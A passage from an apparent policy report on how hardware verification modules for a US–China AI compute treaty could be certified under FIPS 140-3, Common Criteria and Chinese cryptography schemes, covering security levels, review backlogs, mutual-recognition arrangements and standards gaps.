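The tamper-evident flexHEG enclosure corresponds roughly to Level 2, and the tamper-responsive one is closer to Level 4. Even Level 4 only requires the module to erase its keys, not to disable the accelerator.

A typical Level 4 design wraps the circuit board in a flexible sheet printed with fine conducting lines, then sets it in resin. Drilling through a line or connecting two of them changes the electrical resistance. A battery-powered circuit detects the change and erases the keys, even if the module is unplugged. The circuit also monitors temperature, because an attacker can freeze a memory chip to make it keep its contents longer after losing power. It monitors voltage because a brief dip can make a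 processor skip an instruction, such as one that checks a password.

A Level 4 certificate does not indicate how much money an attacker would need to defeat the module. The equipment NIST suggests for physical tests includes craft knives, a rotary tool, dental picks, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun, spray coolant and electronic measuring instruments. Laboratories can choose other tools, and some have much better ones. A government could also use X-ray imaging to plan a route through the sensors, or an ion beam to alter circuits inside a chip. It could practise on as many modules as it could buy.

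Size and heat also make Level 4 hard to achieve for AI hardware. Existing Level 4 products are mostly small security devices that give off little enough heat to work inside a sealed package, whereas an AI chip gives off far too much. Enclosing only the guarantee processor in a Level 4 casing is therefore much more realistic than enclosing the entire accelerator, though it would leave the connection between the two exposed.

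Few companies have experience at Level 4, the highest level. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating in 2025, and any that had only a FIPS 140-2 certificate have since moved to historical status. IBM has sold Level 4 security cards since the 1990s. NIST listed two versions of a recent model, the 4770, as under FIPS 140-3 review in November 2026, but the list does not give the level IBM is seeking. If a treaty required Level 4, new suppliers would have to meet a standard that very few established ones have met.

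### Fees, waiting times and backlog

The government fees are modest. In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 to review a new Level 1 module and $19,000 for Level 4, while Canada charges nothing. Validating a new source of random numbers costs another $5,500, which brings the total for a Level 4 module to $24,500. NIST can charge $4,000 more for a design that takes unusually long to review, and it gives new technology as one of the reasons, so suppliers of the first verification modules might well have to pay it. Later changes mostly cost $2,500 or $5,500 each. Laboratories negotiate their own prices, which are usually considerably higher than the government fee.

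For a new supplier, the delay may matter more than the fees. On 24 November 2026, NIST had 182 modules in its review process. NIST's *Modules In Process* explains who has to act at each stage, which makes it possible to sort the list:

| Who has to act next | Modules |
|---|---|
| Government reviewers: 72 reports under review, 20 sets of replies to check, 12 reports waiting | 104 |
| Laboratories: 50 answering comments, 15 correcting reports after the quick check | 65 |
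| Both, for payment or final checks | 5 |
| Unknown, because the entry is not public | 8 |

More than a third of the modules were therefore waiting for a laboratory to act, often with the supplier's help. Hiring more government reviewers would not have shortened that wait.

The wait for a reviewer seems to have shortened. An Intel module spent 341 days in the process between June 2025 and May 2026, including 250 days waiting for its review to begin, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates. By late November 2026, only 12 modules on the public list were waiting for a reviewer, and eight of them had joined that queue within the previous month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had waited 11 to 15 months. No module under review had spent more than four months in its current period of review.

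As an example of the newer pace, sec-certs first recorded a BlackBerry module at the payment stage on 28 March 2026, and the module reached final checks about eight months later, on 23 November.

These figures leave out the time in the laboratory. On 28 November, NIST listed another 226 modules at that stage, though listing is voluntary and some entries are more than two years old. Alibaba Cloud's module appeared on the list in August 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), and entered the review queue 15 months later. A verification module that took as long as Alibaba's in the laboratory and as long as BlackBerry's in review would need almost two years. A supplier that signed a contract at the end of 2026 would then receive its certificate in late 2028, after flexHEG's 2027 target for large-scale deployment. This estimate is based on only two products, and modules for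 a treaty with high-level political support could presumably get priority.

### What automation has achieved

NIST has been trying to speed up validation with software. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, several laboratories and others. NIST published the report in March 2026, but it covers progress only up to September 2024.

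By then, the team had sorted the test requirements according to whether they involve reading documents, inspecting source code or running the module. It had also built a trial server. A laboratory enters the module's type and security level, and the server determines which requirements apply. The server then lists any missing evidence, produces the public description in a standard format and can issue a trial certificate when everything is complete.

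The first phase covers only software at Level 1. In a later draft guide with the same title, Celi and colleagues describe the tools in use in a laboratory and admit that official reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) lists an April 2026 conference talk on how NIST might deploy the system, which suggests the system was not yet in routine use.

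The software could also help with verification modules, because a complete and consistent report should need fewer rounds of comments. It would do little to speed up the slowest parts of a Level 4 evaluation, because testers still have to cut into the casing and reviewers have to decide whether an unfamiliar design meets the requirements.

### Chinese suppliers and foreign laboratories

The programme accepts modules from anywhere in the world. According to its *Archived Notices*, NIST restated this policy in November 2018, after Congress restricted federal agencies from doing business with certain named companies. NIST said it would keep validating those companies' products, but that a certificate would not entitle agencies to buy them.

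US government agencies may not buy equipment from Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras and one of the companies that Congress named. In November 2026 the government was nonetheless reviewing Hikvision's cryptographic software, and its reviewers were considering the laboratory's replies to their comments. A treaty would also need to separate judging a module from deciding whether to do business with its maker.

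Alibaba Cloud and Feitian, a Chinese maker of security tokens, also had modules on the review list. Laboratories submit a module only after finding that it conforms, so accredited laboratories had already found that all three companies' modules did. Feitian and Huawei had obtained certificates under FIPS 140-2. Two more Chinese products, from Beijing Infosec and Beijing JN TASS, were still in laboratory testing. Both are HSMs, which makes them more relevant to a guarantee processor than Hikvision's software.

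Chinese companies can therefore take part, but on American terms. NIST's own accreditation programme, NVLAP, approves every laboratory. Laboratories in Japan and Taiwan have held this accreditation, so a laboratory need not be in North America. It does have to accept close American supervision:

- At least two of its testers must pass an examination of about 100 questions.
- Assessors visit for two or three days, and may give the laboratory a sample module to test.
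- It must sign an agreement with NIST and conduct all official correspondence in English.
- After its first year, it must submit at least two test reports annually.
- NIST gives penalty points for poor reports, and recommends suspension if a laboratory collects 12 within two years.

These are sensible ways to keep a laboratory competent, but under a treaty they would leave American officials to set the examination, award the penalty points and decide on suspension. A Chinese supplier would also have to show its source code to a laboratory that depends on the US government for its accreditation. Companies accept this to win American customers, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept it for devices that monitor Chinese data centres unless it had similar powers over the same laboratories.

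### How much of a verification module the standard would cover

FIPS 140-3 covers some of the link-hashing module's five requirements much better than others. Protecting the signing key is the standard's main purpose. The requirement for tamper evidence is also close to existing practice, though laboratories do not measure how often inspectors would notice an opened casing. The standard requires a module to authenticate new software before loading it, but a treaty would have to add that both states must sign it.

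The standard gives weaker protection against unwanted output. The supplier has to declare every port and interface, and the laboratory checks them. But the laboratory does not try to predict every byte the module sends, which the example specification requires, so it could miss a few bits of stolen data hidden in an ordinary signature.

The largest gap is that FIPS 140-3 validation does not check whether a module's measurements are accurate. Suppose that a fault makes the link-hashing module drop one packet in ten before hashing the rest. It could still pass every test, because its SHA-384 circuit is correct, its key is safe and its signatures are valid. But its hashes would not match the prover's recordings, so an honest prover would appear to be cheating. A module that counted only half of an accelerator's arithmetic could also pass, and then sign a false statement that the prover had kept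 to the limit.

This gap is easy to overlook because the supplier chooses where to draw the cryptographic boundary. A company could draw it around the signing chip and leave out the optical splitter, the hashing circuits and the clock. It could then advertise a Level 4 certificate, even though the chip would sign whatever the unexamined parts sent it. A treaty specification should therefore define the boundary to include everything from where data enters the module to where the signed report leaves.

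Testing the measurement would be a separate job and would need its own reference workloads, such as the 24 hours of known traffic described in the previous section. A laboratory accredited for FIPS 140-3 could learn to do it, but its current accreditation is not evidence that its staff understand AI accelerators or data-centre networks.

A new supplier could buy a validated signing chip and concentrate on the measuring circuits, because FIPS 140-3 allows one validated module to contain another. The complete device would still need an evaluation, because a secure chip does not protect the wires that lead to it. Both states would also have to trust the chip's maker, and if several suppliers bought the same chip, a single hidden function in it could compromise all of their modules.

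## How Common Criteria certificates are recognised across borders

Common Criteria, the international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, covers far more than cryptography, the subject of FIPS 140-3. Laboratories use it to evaluate passports, firewalls, databases and printers. Whoever writes the requirements for a class of products decides what evaluators must check, so a treaty body could write requirements that include the accuracy of a traffic hash or of a count of arithmetic operations.

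Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), 36 countries, not including China, have agreed to accept Common Criteria certificates, though only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose the company with the link-hashing module wants a Common Criteria certificate. The protection profile sets out what every module of this kind must do. The company writes a security target, which describes its product and explains how the product meets each requirement in the profile. A licensed laboratory checks the security target, examines and attacks the product, and reports to a national certification body, usually a government agency.

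A Common Criteria certificate can cover a single component of a larger product. In April 2024 the Dutch scheme certified the secure processor inside Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip, according to Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2024). The certificate does not cover the rest of the chip. A guarantee processor built into an AI accelerator could be certified in the same way, but as under FIPS 140-3, there is a risk that nobody checks the data it receives.

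How closely the evaluators look depends on the evaluation assurance level, or EAL:

| Level | What the evaluators add | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Test the product against its description and look for publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2 | Review an outline of the design and the supplier's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Check security at the supplier's development sites | Basic |
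| EAL4 | Inspect source code or circuit designs | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Check a design written in a more structured, partly formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Check a mathematical model of the security rules | High |
| EAL7 | Check a mathematical description of the design itself | High |

Suppliers can choose to meet individual requirements above the level they claim, which is then marked with a plus sign. STMicroelectronics sells TPMs at EAL4+ that passed the attack tests normally required only at EAL6 and EAL7. IC3S, India's certification scheme, cautions that a higher level means evaluators have verified the supplier's claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

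The top levels suit simple devices such as data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. The link-hashing module's optical splitter is supposed to do the same. Fox-IT's data diode has an EAL7+ certificate from the Netherlands, and Arbit's, which handles 10 gigabits a second, had one from Germany. The cable in the link-hashing example carries 80 times as much, and a complete module with replaceable software would be much harder to describe mathematically. A supplier might reasonably aim for EAL7 on the one-way input and a lower level for the rest.

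### A profile for verification modules

A protection profile defines the product's boundary, lists the threats to the product, states assumptions about where it will run, and sets requirements. For link-hashing modules, the boundary would again have to extend from the splitter to the signed report. The threats would include a prover who opens the enclosure or replays an old report, and a supplier who keeps a copy of the signing key.

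A protection profile's assumptions are easy to get wrong, and evaluators do not test attacks that the assumptions rule out. The existing profile for network devices assumes that the owner keeps the device in a physically secure place and that its administrators are trustworthy. Under a treaty, the owner is the prover and the administrators are the prover's employees. If a module profile included the same two assumptions, a module could pass without anybody trying to open it.

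The Common Criteria catalogue of ready-made requirements covers signatures, clocks and tamper detection, but not hashing every packet on a cable in the right order. Specification writers can add their own requirements, provided that evaluators can test them.

CCRA members give the most recognition to certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes with the endorsement of the CCRA's management committee. ND iTC, the community for network devices, classes its tests as mandatory, so evaluators in every member country have to use them.

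Writing a profile can take years. One community covers dedicated security components, which are parts such as TPMs that hold keys for a larger device. It published its first draft document in December 2016 and version 1.0 of its profile in September 2020, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. At that pace, a community for verification modules that began in January 2027 would finish in October 2030. It could save time by taking the key storage requirements from the earlier profile and writing only the part about measurement.

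Chinese negotiators would probably object to leaving the drafting to a CCRA community. The drive encryption community is revising its profiles to match CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms, and China has no vote on the committee that endorses these communities. The criteria a treaty module must meet to pass are also partly political. It seems more realistic for the treaty parties to appoint the authors and approve the final text, while using the Common Criteria format so that existing laboratories can work with it.

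### How the CCRA works

The current Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement dates from 2014, and its participants are government agencies. Under Article 18 it is not legally binding, although Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) calls it a treaty. Authorising members issue certificates that the other members recognise, while consuming members recognise certificates but do not issue them.

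Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* listed 18 authorising and 18 consuming members on 24 September 2026. The authorising members include the United States, Germany, France, Japan, India, Malaysia, Singapore and Qatar, and the consuming members include the United Kingdom, Israel, Ukraine and Pakistan. The total may now be slightly above 36, because the annual signing ceremony for new members was due to take place in Rome five days later. The programme, ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026), does not name the countries, and they may already have been on the list. The CCRA announced Ukraine as a member in June 2025, before the ceremony in South Korea that Interfax-Ukraine (2025) describes as the last step in joining.

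A country needs the unanimous consent of existing members to join. If it wants to issue certificates, experts from other members must also examine its certification body. They read its procedures and follow its work on real products, which the CCRA calls shadow certification. Qatar joined as a consuming member in 2015. Officials from India and Malaysia later audited its scheme and reported to the CCRA. Qatar became an authorising member in 2023 (Gulf Times, *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA*, 2023). Poland took a little over four years to move from consuming to authorising member. Ukraine is now attempting the same change. ICTIP, the Ukrainian institute that sent its laboratory head to the CCRA's April 2026 meeting, says that taking part in the governing bodies is one of the conditions.

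Members reassess each established certification body at least every five years. They check competence and consistency, such as whether a Japanese body would accept the same evidence as a French one. These checks would be less likely to reveal that a government had ordered its own certification body to overlook a particular flaw, because the auditors see only a sample of the body's work and the body can prepare for the visit.

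Article 3 of the arrangement allows a member to refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national law, and in particular if the product would protect classified information. A government could easily argue that this exception covers a device installed in its most sensitive data centres. Members can also still decide what to buy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers to consider a vendor's reputation and country of origin as well as the certificate.

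A member can leave the arrangement by giving written notice, or stay and stop issuing certificates. The United Kingdom stopped issuing them in 2019 because it thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and few British companies wanted it. New Zealand followed in 2021. Neither decision did much harm, because suppliers could go to another country's scheme. But if a treaty relied on two certification bodies and one of them closed, the other state would have to choose between trusting only its own certificates and suspending the installation of new modules.

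### What members agree to recognise

CCRA members recognise certificates up to EAL2. If a product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, they also recognise checks from levels up to EAL4 that the profile includes. Without such a profile, they treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. Fox-IT's EAL7+ data diode therefore counts as an EAL2 product in the other 35 countries, unless they choose to recognise a higher level.

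The limit was higher under the earlier CCRA, the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), which covered any product up to EAL4. The 2014 text replaced it, with a transition that ended in September 2017, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's certification body.

EAL2 leaves out some of the most useful checks for a verification module. The supplier does not have to show its source code or circuit designs, and nobody has to visit its development sites, so an evaluator would have little chance of noticing a hidden function. A collaborative profile could require both checks, since review of source code and circuit designs starts at EAL4 and site visits start at EAL3.

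It could not require resistance to a strong attacker. Evaluators measure attacks with a points system from the Common Methodology, the handbook that accompanies the criteria. They add up points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's skill, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. An attack on the module's enclosure might score as follows:

| Factor | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
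| Time | Between one and two months | 7 |
| Skill | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, because the design is open | 0 |
| Access | Unlimited, because the module is in the prover's building | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, but available to buy | 4 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

To pass at EAL2, a product must have no workable attack that scores below 10. The threshold is 14 at EAL4, 20 at EAL5, and 25 at EAL6 and EAL7. A module that one expert could open within two months would therefore pass at EAL4 and could hold the strongest certificate that CCRA members have agreed to recognise, even though a government could assign a hundred experts to open it.

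The calculation also puts open designs at a disadvantage. A secret design can earn up to 11 points because the attacker must first obtain the plans, and an open module has to make up those points with a stronger enclosure. This is probably a reasonable trade-off in a treaty, because the prover's intelligence service might obtain secret plans anyway, and the verifier's experts can look for flaws in public ones.

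Even 25 points would not rule out a state attacker. An attack that took several experts with specialised equipment three to four months would reach that score. A verifier should care more about whether the same team would need another three months to attack the next module. The general points system does not separate discovering an attack from repeating it, but smart card evaluators score the two separately. A treaty profile should do the same and set a minimum score for repeating the attack.

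### Higher limits in Europe

European governments have recognised one another's security certificates since 1998, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. Under the current version of their agreement, SOG-IS (2010), members accept certificates up to EAL4 for any product. They accept certificates up to EAL7 in two technical domains where their laboratories have worked out common attack methods: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware with security boxes, such as payment terminals. Payment terminals have protective casings similar to a module's secure enclosure.

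Members accept these higher certificates only from bodies that have qualified in the domain. An older list from ANSSI, the French certification body, names five for smart cards: those of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, which has since stopped issuing certificates. Italy, Norway and Sweden also ran certification bodies, but these had not qualified, so even allies that generally trusted their certificates did not rely on them for protection against the hardest attacks.

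The European Union is now replacing SOG-IS certificates with its own scheme, EUCC, whose certificates every member state must recognise. *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes the scheme as voluntary and based on the SOG-IS framework. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high". At the high level, a product must resist at least the strength of attacker required at EAL4. The scheme normally reserves tests against stronger attackers for the two technical domains and for approved protection profiles. In mid-2026, France was issuing EUCC certificates at EAL4+ and EAL5+ for identity-card products, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*.

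| Arrangement | Limit for any product | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA, 2000 | EAL4 | None |
| CCRA, 2014 | EAL2 | Checks up to EAL4 under a collaborative profile |
| SOG-IS, 2010 | EAL4 | EAL7 in two technical domains |
| EUCC | Normally the EAL4 attacker | The strongest attacker, in the technical domains or under approved profiles |

The higher limits are workable partly because laboratories get frequent practice. In May 2024 alone, France issued five certificates to Samsung Electronics for families of smart-card chips, all of which had undergone the strongest attack tests. Laboratories that do this work every week can compare results and keep up with new methods. Verification modules would be a much smaller market, perhaps a handful of designs, so a laboratory that tested nothing else would soon fall behind. Treaty parties would do better to use laboratories that also test smart cards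 or payment terminals.

### What is known about China's absence

Like Russia, China is outside the CCRA, but it uses the same criteria. Its national standard *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024), which took effect in November 2024, sets out the assurance requirements from which the EALs are built. Disagreement over the technical method is therefore unlikely to explain why China has stayed out.

Neither the Chinese government nor the CCRA appears to have explained publicly why China is not a member. It is also unclear whether China has ever applied, or whether a member would have blocked its application.

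The remaining evidence concerns China's domestic rules. In August 2007 China notified the World Trade Organization of 13 proposed regulations that would require testing and certification for a range of commercial security products, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable on WikiLeaks (2008). The president of a state-sanctioned Chinese business group told state media in 2008 that related disclosure rules were meant to help China's security industry develop. Neither statement mentions the CCRA, but a government that wanted to test foreign products itself and help domestic suppliers grow would have had little reason to join an arrangement for accepting foreign certificates.

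Distrust of the other members may also have played a part, though this too is inference. The American scheme has its offices at Fort Meade, home of the NSA, Spain's belongs to its national intelligence centre, and Greece's representative is its intelligence service. If China wanted to issue certificates, agencies like these could send the auditors. The wish to control testing at home explains why China joined neither as an issuing member nor as a consuming member. Distrust of auditors could explain only the first, because consuming members do not have to submit a certification body for inspection.

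### Chinese products with European certificates

Chinese companies can still get Common Criteria certificates, because a supplier may apply to a scheme outside its own country. The CCRA's product list from June 2024 includes these examples:

| Product | Level | Issued by | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei GaussDB (openGauss) database | EAL4+ | Netherlands | August 2027 |
| Hillstone A-Series firewall | EAL4 | Netherlands | September 2027 |
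| Huawei GaussDB 200 database | EAL2+ | Spain | March 2027 |
| Huawei OceanStor Dorado V6 storage software | EAL3+ | Spain | June 2026 |

To reach EAL4, the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and Hillstone had to let evaluators working under the Dutch scheme inspect how their products were built. Both companies were therefore willing to disclose this information to a laboratory answerable to a NATO government. However, none of these products has to withstand being cut open, so the certificates do not show that a Chinese supplier could get a tamper-resistant module certified under a European scheme.

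The choice of schemes is an advantage over FIPS 140-3, under which every laboratory answers to NIST. A Chinese company that did not want to use a European scheme could apply in Malaysia, Singapore or Qatar, and American buyers could recognise the result within the usual limits. An American module maker could do the same, which would give the Chinese government a certificate from a country that is not a US treaty ally. But China would not be obliged to accept it without a new agreement.

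### Two ways to include China

China could join the CCRA. It has already adopted the standard, and the CCRA is not purely Western, since India chairs its development board until April 2028. India and Pakistan are both members, so rivalry alone does not keep a country out. Every other member state would in principle recognise certificates from a Chinese authorising body.

Any existing member could veto China's application. If China joined as a consuming member in 2027 and then moved as fast as Poland or Qatar, other members would start recognising its certificates between 2031 and 2035. Until then, China would be accepting certificates from American bodies while the United States accepted none from China. Beijing would be unlikely to tolerate this for devices inside its own data centres.

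Membership would also achieve less than it seems to, because both governments could still invoke the exception for classified information and neither would have agreed to recognise tests against an attacker stronger than the one assumed at EAL4. The CCRA was designed to save suppliers from repeating tests, and its members can tolerate an occasional bad certificate because each still decides what to buy.

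The treaty parties could instead write a separate arrangement covering one protection profile. They could keep the Common Criteria vocabulary, the points system and shadow certification, all of which laboratories in both countries could learn from published documents, and change the rules that do not suit a treaty. The profile would require the strongest attack tests, source-code inspection and site visits, and both states would have to recognise the results in full. Neither could refuse a valid certificate on grounds of national security, and a state that wanted to leave would have to give enough notice for the other to replace its certificates.

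SOG-IS is a better model than the CCRA for treaty verification modules, because its members recognise high-level certificates only in narrow fields and only from bodies that have shown they can do the work. But SOG-IS grew out of years of cooperation between friendly governments, and the United States and China would start without that trust or shared experience.

Peer assessment would be especially awkward with only two members. India and Malaysia could assess Qatar's scheme with little at stake, but American auditors who found fault with a Chinese certification body would appear to be obstructing the treaty, and Chinese auditors would face the same suspicion. If Singapore or Malaysia also joined, their officials could lead the audits, and the United States and China could send observers. Singapore and Malaysia already have authorising bodies in the CCRA, and Singapore's has certified several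 data diodes against the strongest attack tests.

The separate arrangement looks more useful, even though it would have to start from nothing. It would need the consent of a few governments instead of 36, and it could cover the attacks that matter. It would still take years, because the parties would have to wait for the profile, perhaps until 2030, and the certification bodies would have to practise on trial products before either state relied on them. The parties could shorten the wait by having the bodies practise on existing security chips while the profile is being written.

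## China's certification schemes and their openness to foreign suppliers

If the United States and China wrote their own arrangement for certifying verification modules, China has four certification schemes for security products that it might adapt to run its side. English-language accounts often confuse these schemes.

| Scheme | Legal basis | Who tests | Who certifies | Must a supplier take part? |
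|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cryptography certification | Cryptography Law and State Council regulations | Laboratories with approval from the State Cryptography Administration | Bodies with approval from the market regulator | Usually not, but some products and uses require it |
| Certification of critical network equipment and dedicated security products | Cybersecurity Law | Laboratories on a government list | Certification bodies on a government list | Yes, before sale |
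| Evaluation by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | The centre's mandate from the central authorities | The centre | The centre | No |
| "Secure and reliable" assessment | Government procurement policy | The same centre and a state secrecy laboratory | The same two bodies, which publish a list | No, but state buyers use the list |

**Commercial cryptography certification** is the closest Chinese counterpart to FIPS 140-3. Chinese law reserves "core" and "common" cryptography for state secrets, and "commercial" cryptography protects everything else. If China treated a data centre's work as a state secret, a module installed there might fall outside this scheme. Under the State Council's *Commercial Cryptography Regulations* (2023), the State Cryptography Administration approves the laboratories. The State Administration for Market Regulation approves the certification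 bodies after consulting the cryptography regulator.

**Certification of critical network equipment and dedicated security products** covers four kinds of equipment, such as very fast routers, and 34 kinds of security product, such as firewalls, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's catalogue (2023). Since July 2023, the listed security products have had to pass either certification or testing before sale (Cyberspace Administration of China, notice on dedicated security products, 2023).

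Under the Certification and Accreditation Administration's *Implementation Rules* (2023), a certification body normally issues a certificate within 60 days of accepting an application, and the certificate lasts five years. This process is far quicker than FIPS 140-3, which might take about two years, but 60 days would leave little time to attack an unfamiliar module.

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center tests products, analyses vulnerabilities and assesses security staff, according to its *Evaluation Notice* (2023). It evaluates products against GB/T 18336, the Chinese version of Common Criteria, and uses the same assurance levels. Western researchers have long linked the centre to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. American suppliers would be as wary of showing it unpublished designs as Chinese suppliers would be of showing theirs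 to the NSA.

**"Secure and reliable" assessments** help state buyers choose domestic technology. The centre published its first list, covering processors, operating systems and databases, in December 2023, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. AI chips were added in May 2026. Nine chips from seven makers were listed, including Huawei's Ascend 910 (Li Na, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, 2026). MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) identifies the second assessor as the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center.

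Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip companies, is not on the list. Makers choose whether to submit their chips, so its absence does not show that its chips failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. A good result also does not guarantee sales. Huawei's HarmonyOS had a top security rating but missed the shortlist for one of the largest government purchases of desktop operating systems, as Levi Li (2026) reports in *Huawei HarmonyOS misses China government OS shortlist despite top security rating*.

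The Cyberspace Administration's *Measures for Cybersecurity Labels* (2026) introduced a voluntary cybersecurity label for internet-connected products in April 2026. This label is separate from all four schemes.

### From product approvals to voluntary certification

China issued its first commercial cryptography regulations in October 1999. The government came to require approval for companies to make or sell cryptographic products, and for each product model. Foreign-invested companies also needed permission to use foreign cryptography in China. In September 2017, the State Council abolished the approvals for making and selling cryptographic products and for using foreign ones, according to *Compliance for Foreign Commercial Cryptography Products in Corporate Digital Transformation*, a guide by Fu, Zhou and Tan, lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood Mallesons.

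The State Cryptography Administration stopped certifying individual models when the Cryptography Law took effect on 1 January 2020, and existing certificates became invalid on 1 July. Holders could exchange them for certificates under the new scheme, which kept the original expiry dates, as Zhao (2020) explained for SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

On 11 May 2020, the two regulators published the new scheme's first product catalogue, which listed 22 types, including cryptographic modules. They added six more in 2022 and four in a third batch on 19 March 2025, according to SESEC.

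One entry in the third batch is a useful precedent for verification modules. It covers cryptographic modules inside programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. The catalogue requires these modules to meet GM/T 0028, which covers the general security of cryptographic modules, and GM/T 0119, which covers the use of cryptography in industrial controllers.

The regulators could add verification modules in the same way, pairing GM/T 0028 with a new standard for measuring AI workloads. That would close the main gap in FIPS 140-3, which does not check a module's measurements. Adding them might take a while, because almost three years passed between the second and third batches, but two governments that had just signed a treaty could presumably move faster.

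### What the law makes compulsory

Commentators disagree about whether makers must certify their cryptographic products. Zhao wrote in March 2020 that the catalogue would list products that needed certification before sale. Two months later Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, described the scheme as voluntary. SESEC's account of the third batch describes certification as both voluntary and required before sale.

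Much of the confusion comes from two catalogues with similar purposes. The commercial cryptography catalogue lists products that makers can have certified under that scheme, while the catalogue of critical network equipment and dedicated security products lists products that makers may not sell without certification or testing.

The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) encourages makers to seek certification voluntarily (Article 25) and makes it a condition of sale only for cryptographic products in the critical-equipment catalogue (Article 26). Equipment for virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic over public links, is in both that catalogue and the cryptography catalogue, so its maker must have it certified before selling it. General cryptographic modules are only in the cryptography catalogue, so a company can lawfully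 sell one without a certificate.

Additional rules apply to products installed in critical information infrastructure, the legal term for networks and systems, in sectors such as energy and finance, whose failure could seriously harm the country. The State Cryptography Administration's *Provisions on Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025) require operators of these systems to use cryptographic products that are certified and algorithms that the regulator has reviewed, and to assess their use of cryptography every year. An operator that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to one million yuan, or roughly $140,000.

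Other customers ask for certificates because of their sector's rules. SESEC reports that banks require them and car makers increasingly do, while some sectors have not asked for them. Fu and colleagues write that the national standard for protecting computer networks calls for approved cryptographic products in all but the least sensitive systems.

The American company could therefore sell a link-hashing module in China without a cryptography certificate, but many of the data centres covered by a treaty might be unable to use it. It is unclear how many AI data centres China has designated as critical infrastructure, though the largest are probably among them.

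The module might also fall into the critical-equipment catalogue. One of the 34 security products listed there is a "network security audit" device, which collects and analyses records of network activity to trace events and find violations or anomalies. A guarantee processor that checks for treaty breaches is close to that description. A module that only hashes traffic fits less well, because somebody else does the analysis. The treaty parties should settle the classification before suppliers start building, because it determines whether the module must be certified before it can be sold.

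The server containing the module would probably not need certification under this catalogue. The only servers it covers are rack servers with at least eight central processors, and a typical AI server has two, plus its accelerators.

### How GM/T 0028 compares with the international standard

Chinese laboratories test cryptographic modules against GM/T 0028, using the procedures in its companion standard, GM/T 0039. The current editions of both date from December 2024 and took effect on 1 July 2025. In October 2025 the standards retailer ChineseStandard.net was offering to translate the new GM/T 0028 to order for $1,259 (*GM/T 0028-2024 English PDF*). The technical comparison below uses the previous editions, which were already on sale in English.

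| | Chinese standards | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and tests | GM/T 0028 and GM/T 0039 | ISO/IEC 19790 and ISO/IEC 24759 |
| Current editions | 2024 | 2025 |
| Security levels | Four, across 11 areas | Four, across 11 areas |
| Physical security | Rises from production-grade parts at Level 1 to sensors around the whole module at Level 4 | Follows the same progression |
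| Algorithms | Those with Chinese approval, such as SM2, SM3 and SM4 | A default list, which a national programme can replace |
| Test evidence | Set procedures, plus documents that the maker must submit | Set methods, plus evidence that the maker must provide |

Despite these similarities, the State Cryptography Administration's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2014), the previous edition of GM/T 0028, is officially "non-equivalent" to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. Chinese standards writers use three labels for standards based on international ones. An "identical" standard has the same technical content. In a "modified" standard, the drafters have changed some requirements and identified the changes. A "non-equivalent" standard has different content, and the drafters have not identified all the differences.

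A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a module passing one standard would pass the other. Suppose both standards require a casing to resist drilling, but only one specifies the drill bit. A casing could pass in Beijing and fail in Maryland even if both laboratories did their work properly. Somebody would have to compare the two standards clause by clause before either state could accept the other's results.

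ChineseStandard.net's *GM/T 0039-2024 English PDF* shows that the previous edition of the test standard was also non-equivalent to ISO/IEC 24759. Its table of contents lists about 15 pages on physical security and about two on attacks that do not open the casing, such as measuring power use, which suggests that Chinese testers were concentrating on physical security. The link-hashing specification has a demanding test for leaks through power use, so a treaty would probably have to supply its own method.

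The Chinese drafters finished their latest edition shortly before ISO published its own, which is another reason for a treaty to name fixed editions. If the treaty cited only "the latest version" of each standard, its requirements would change whenever one of three organisations revised its text. Both states should have to agree to any replacement.

One company can work to both the American and Chinese standards. Feitian, which has held American certificates, helped draft the earlier editions of both GM/T 0028 and GM/T 0039. A foreign company would lack that drafting experience and have to learn the Chinese standards from the published text.

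### What a foreign maker would have to do

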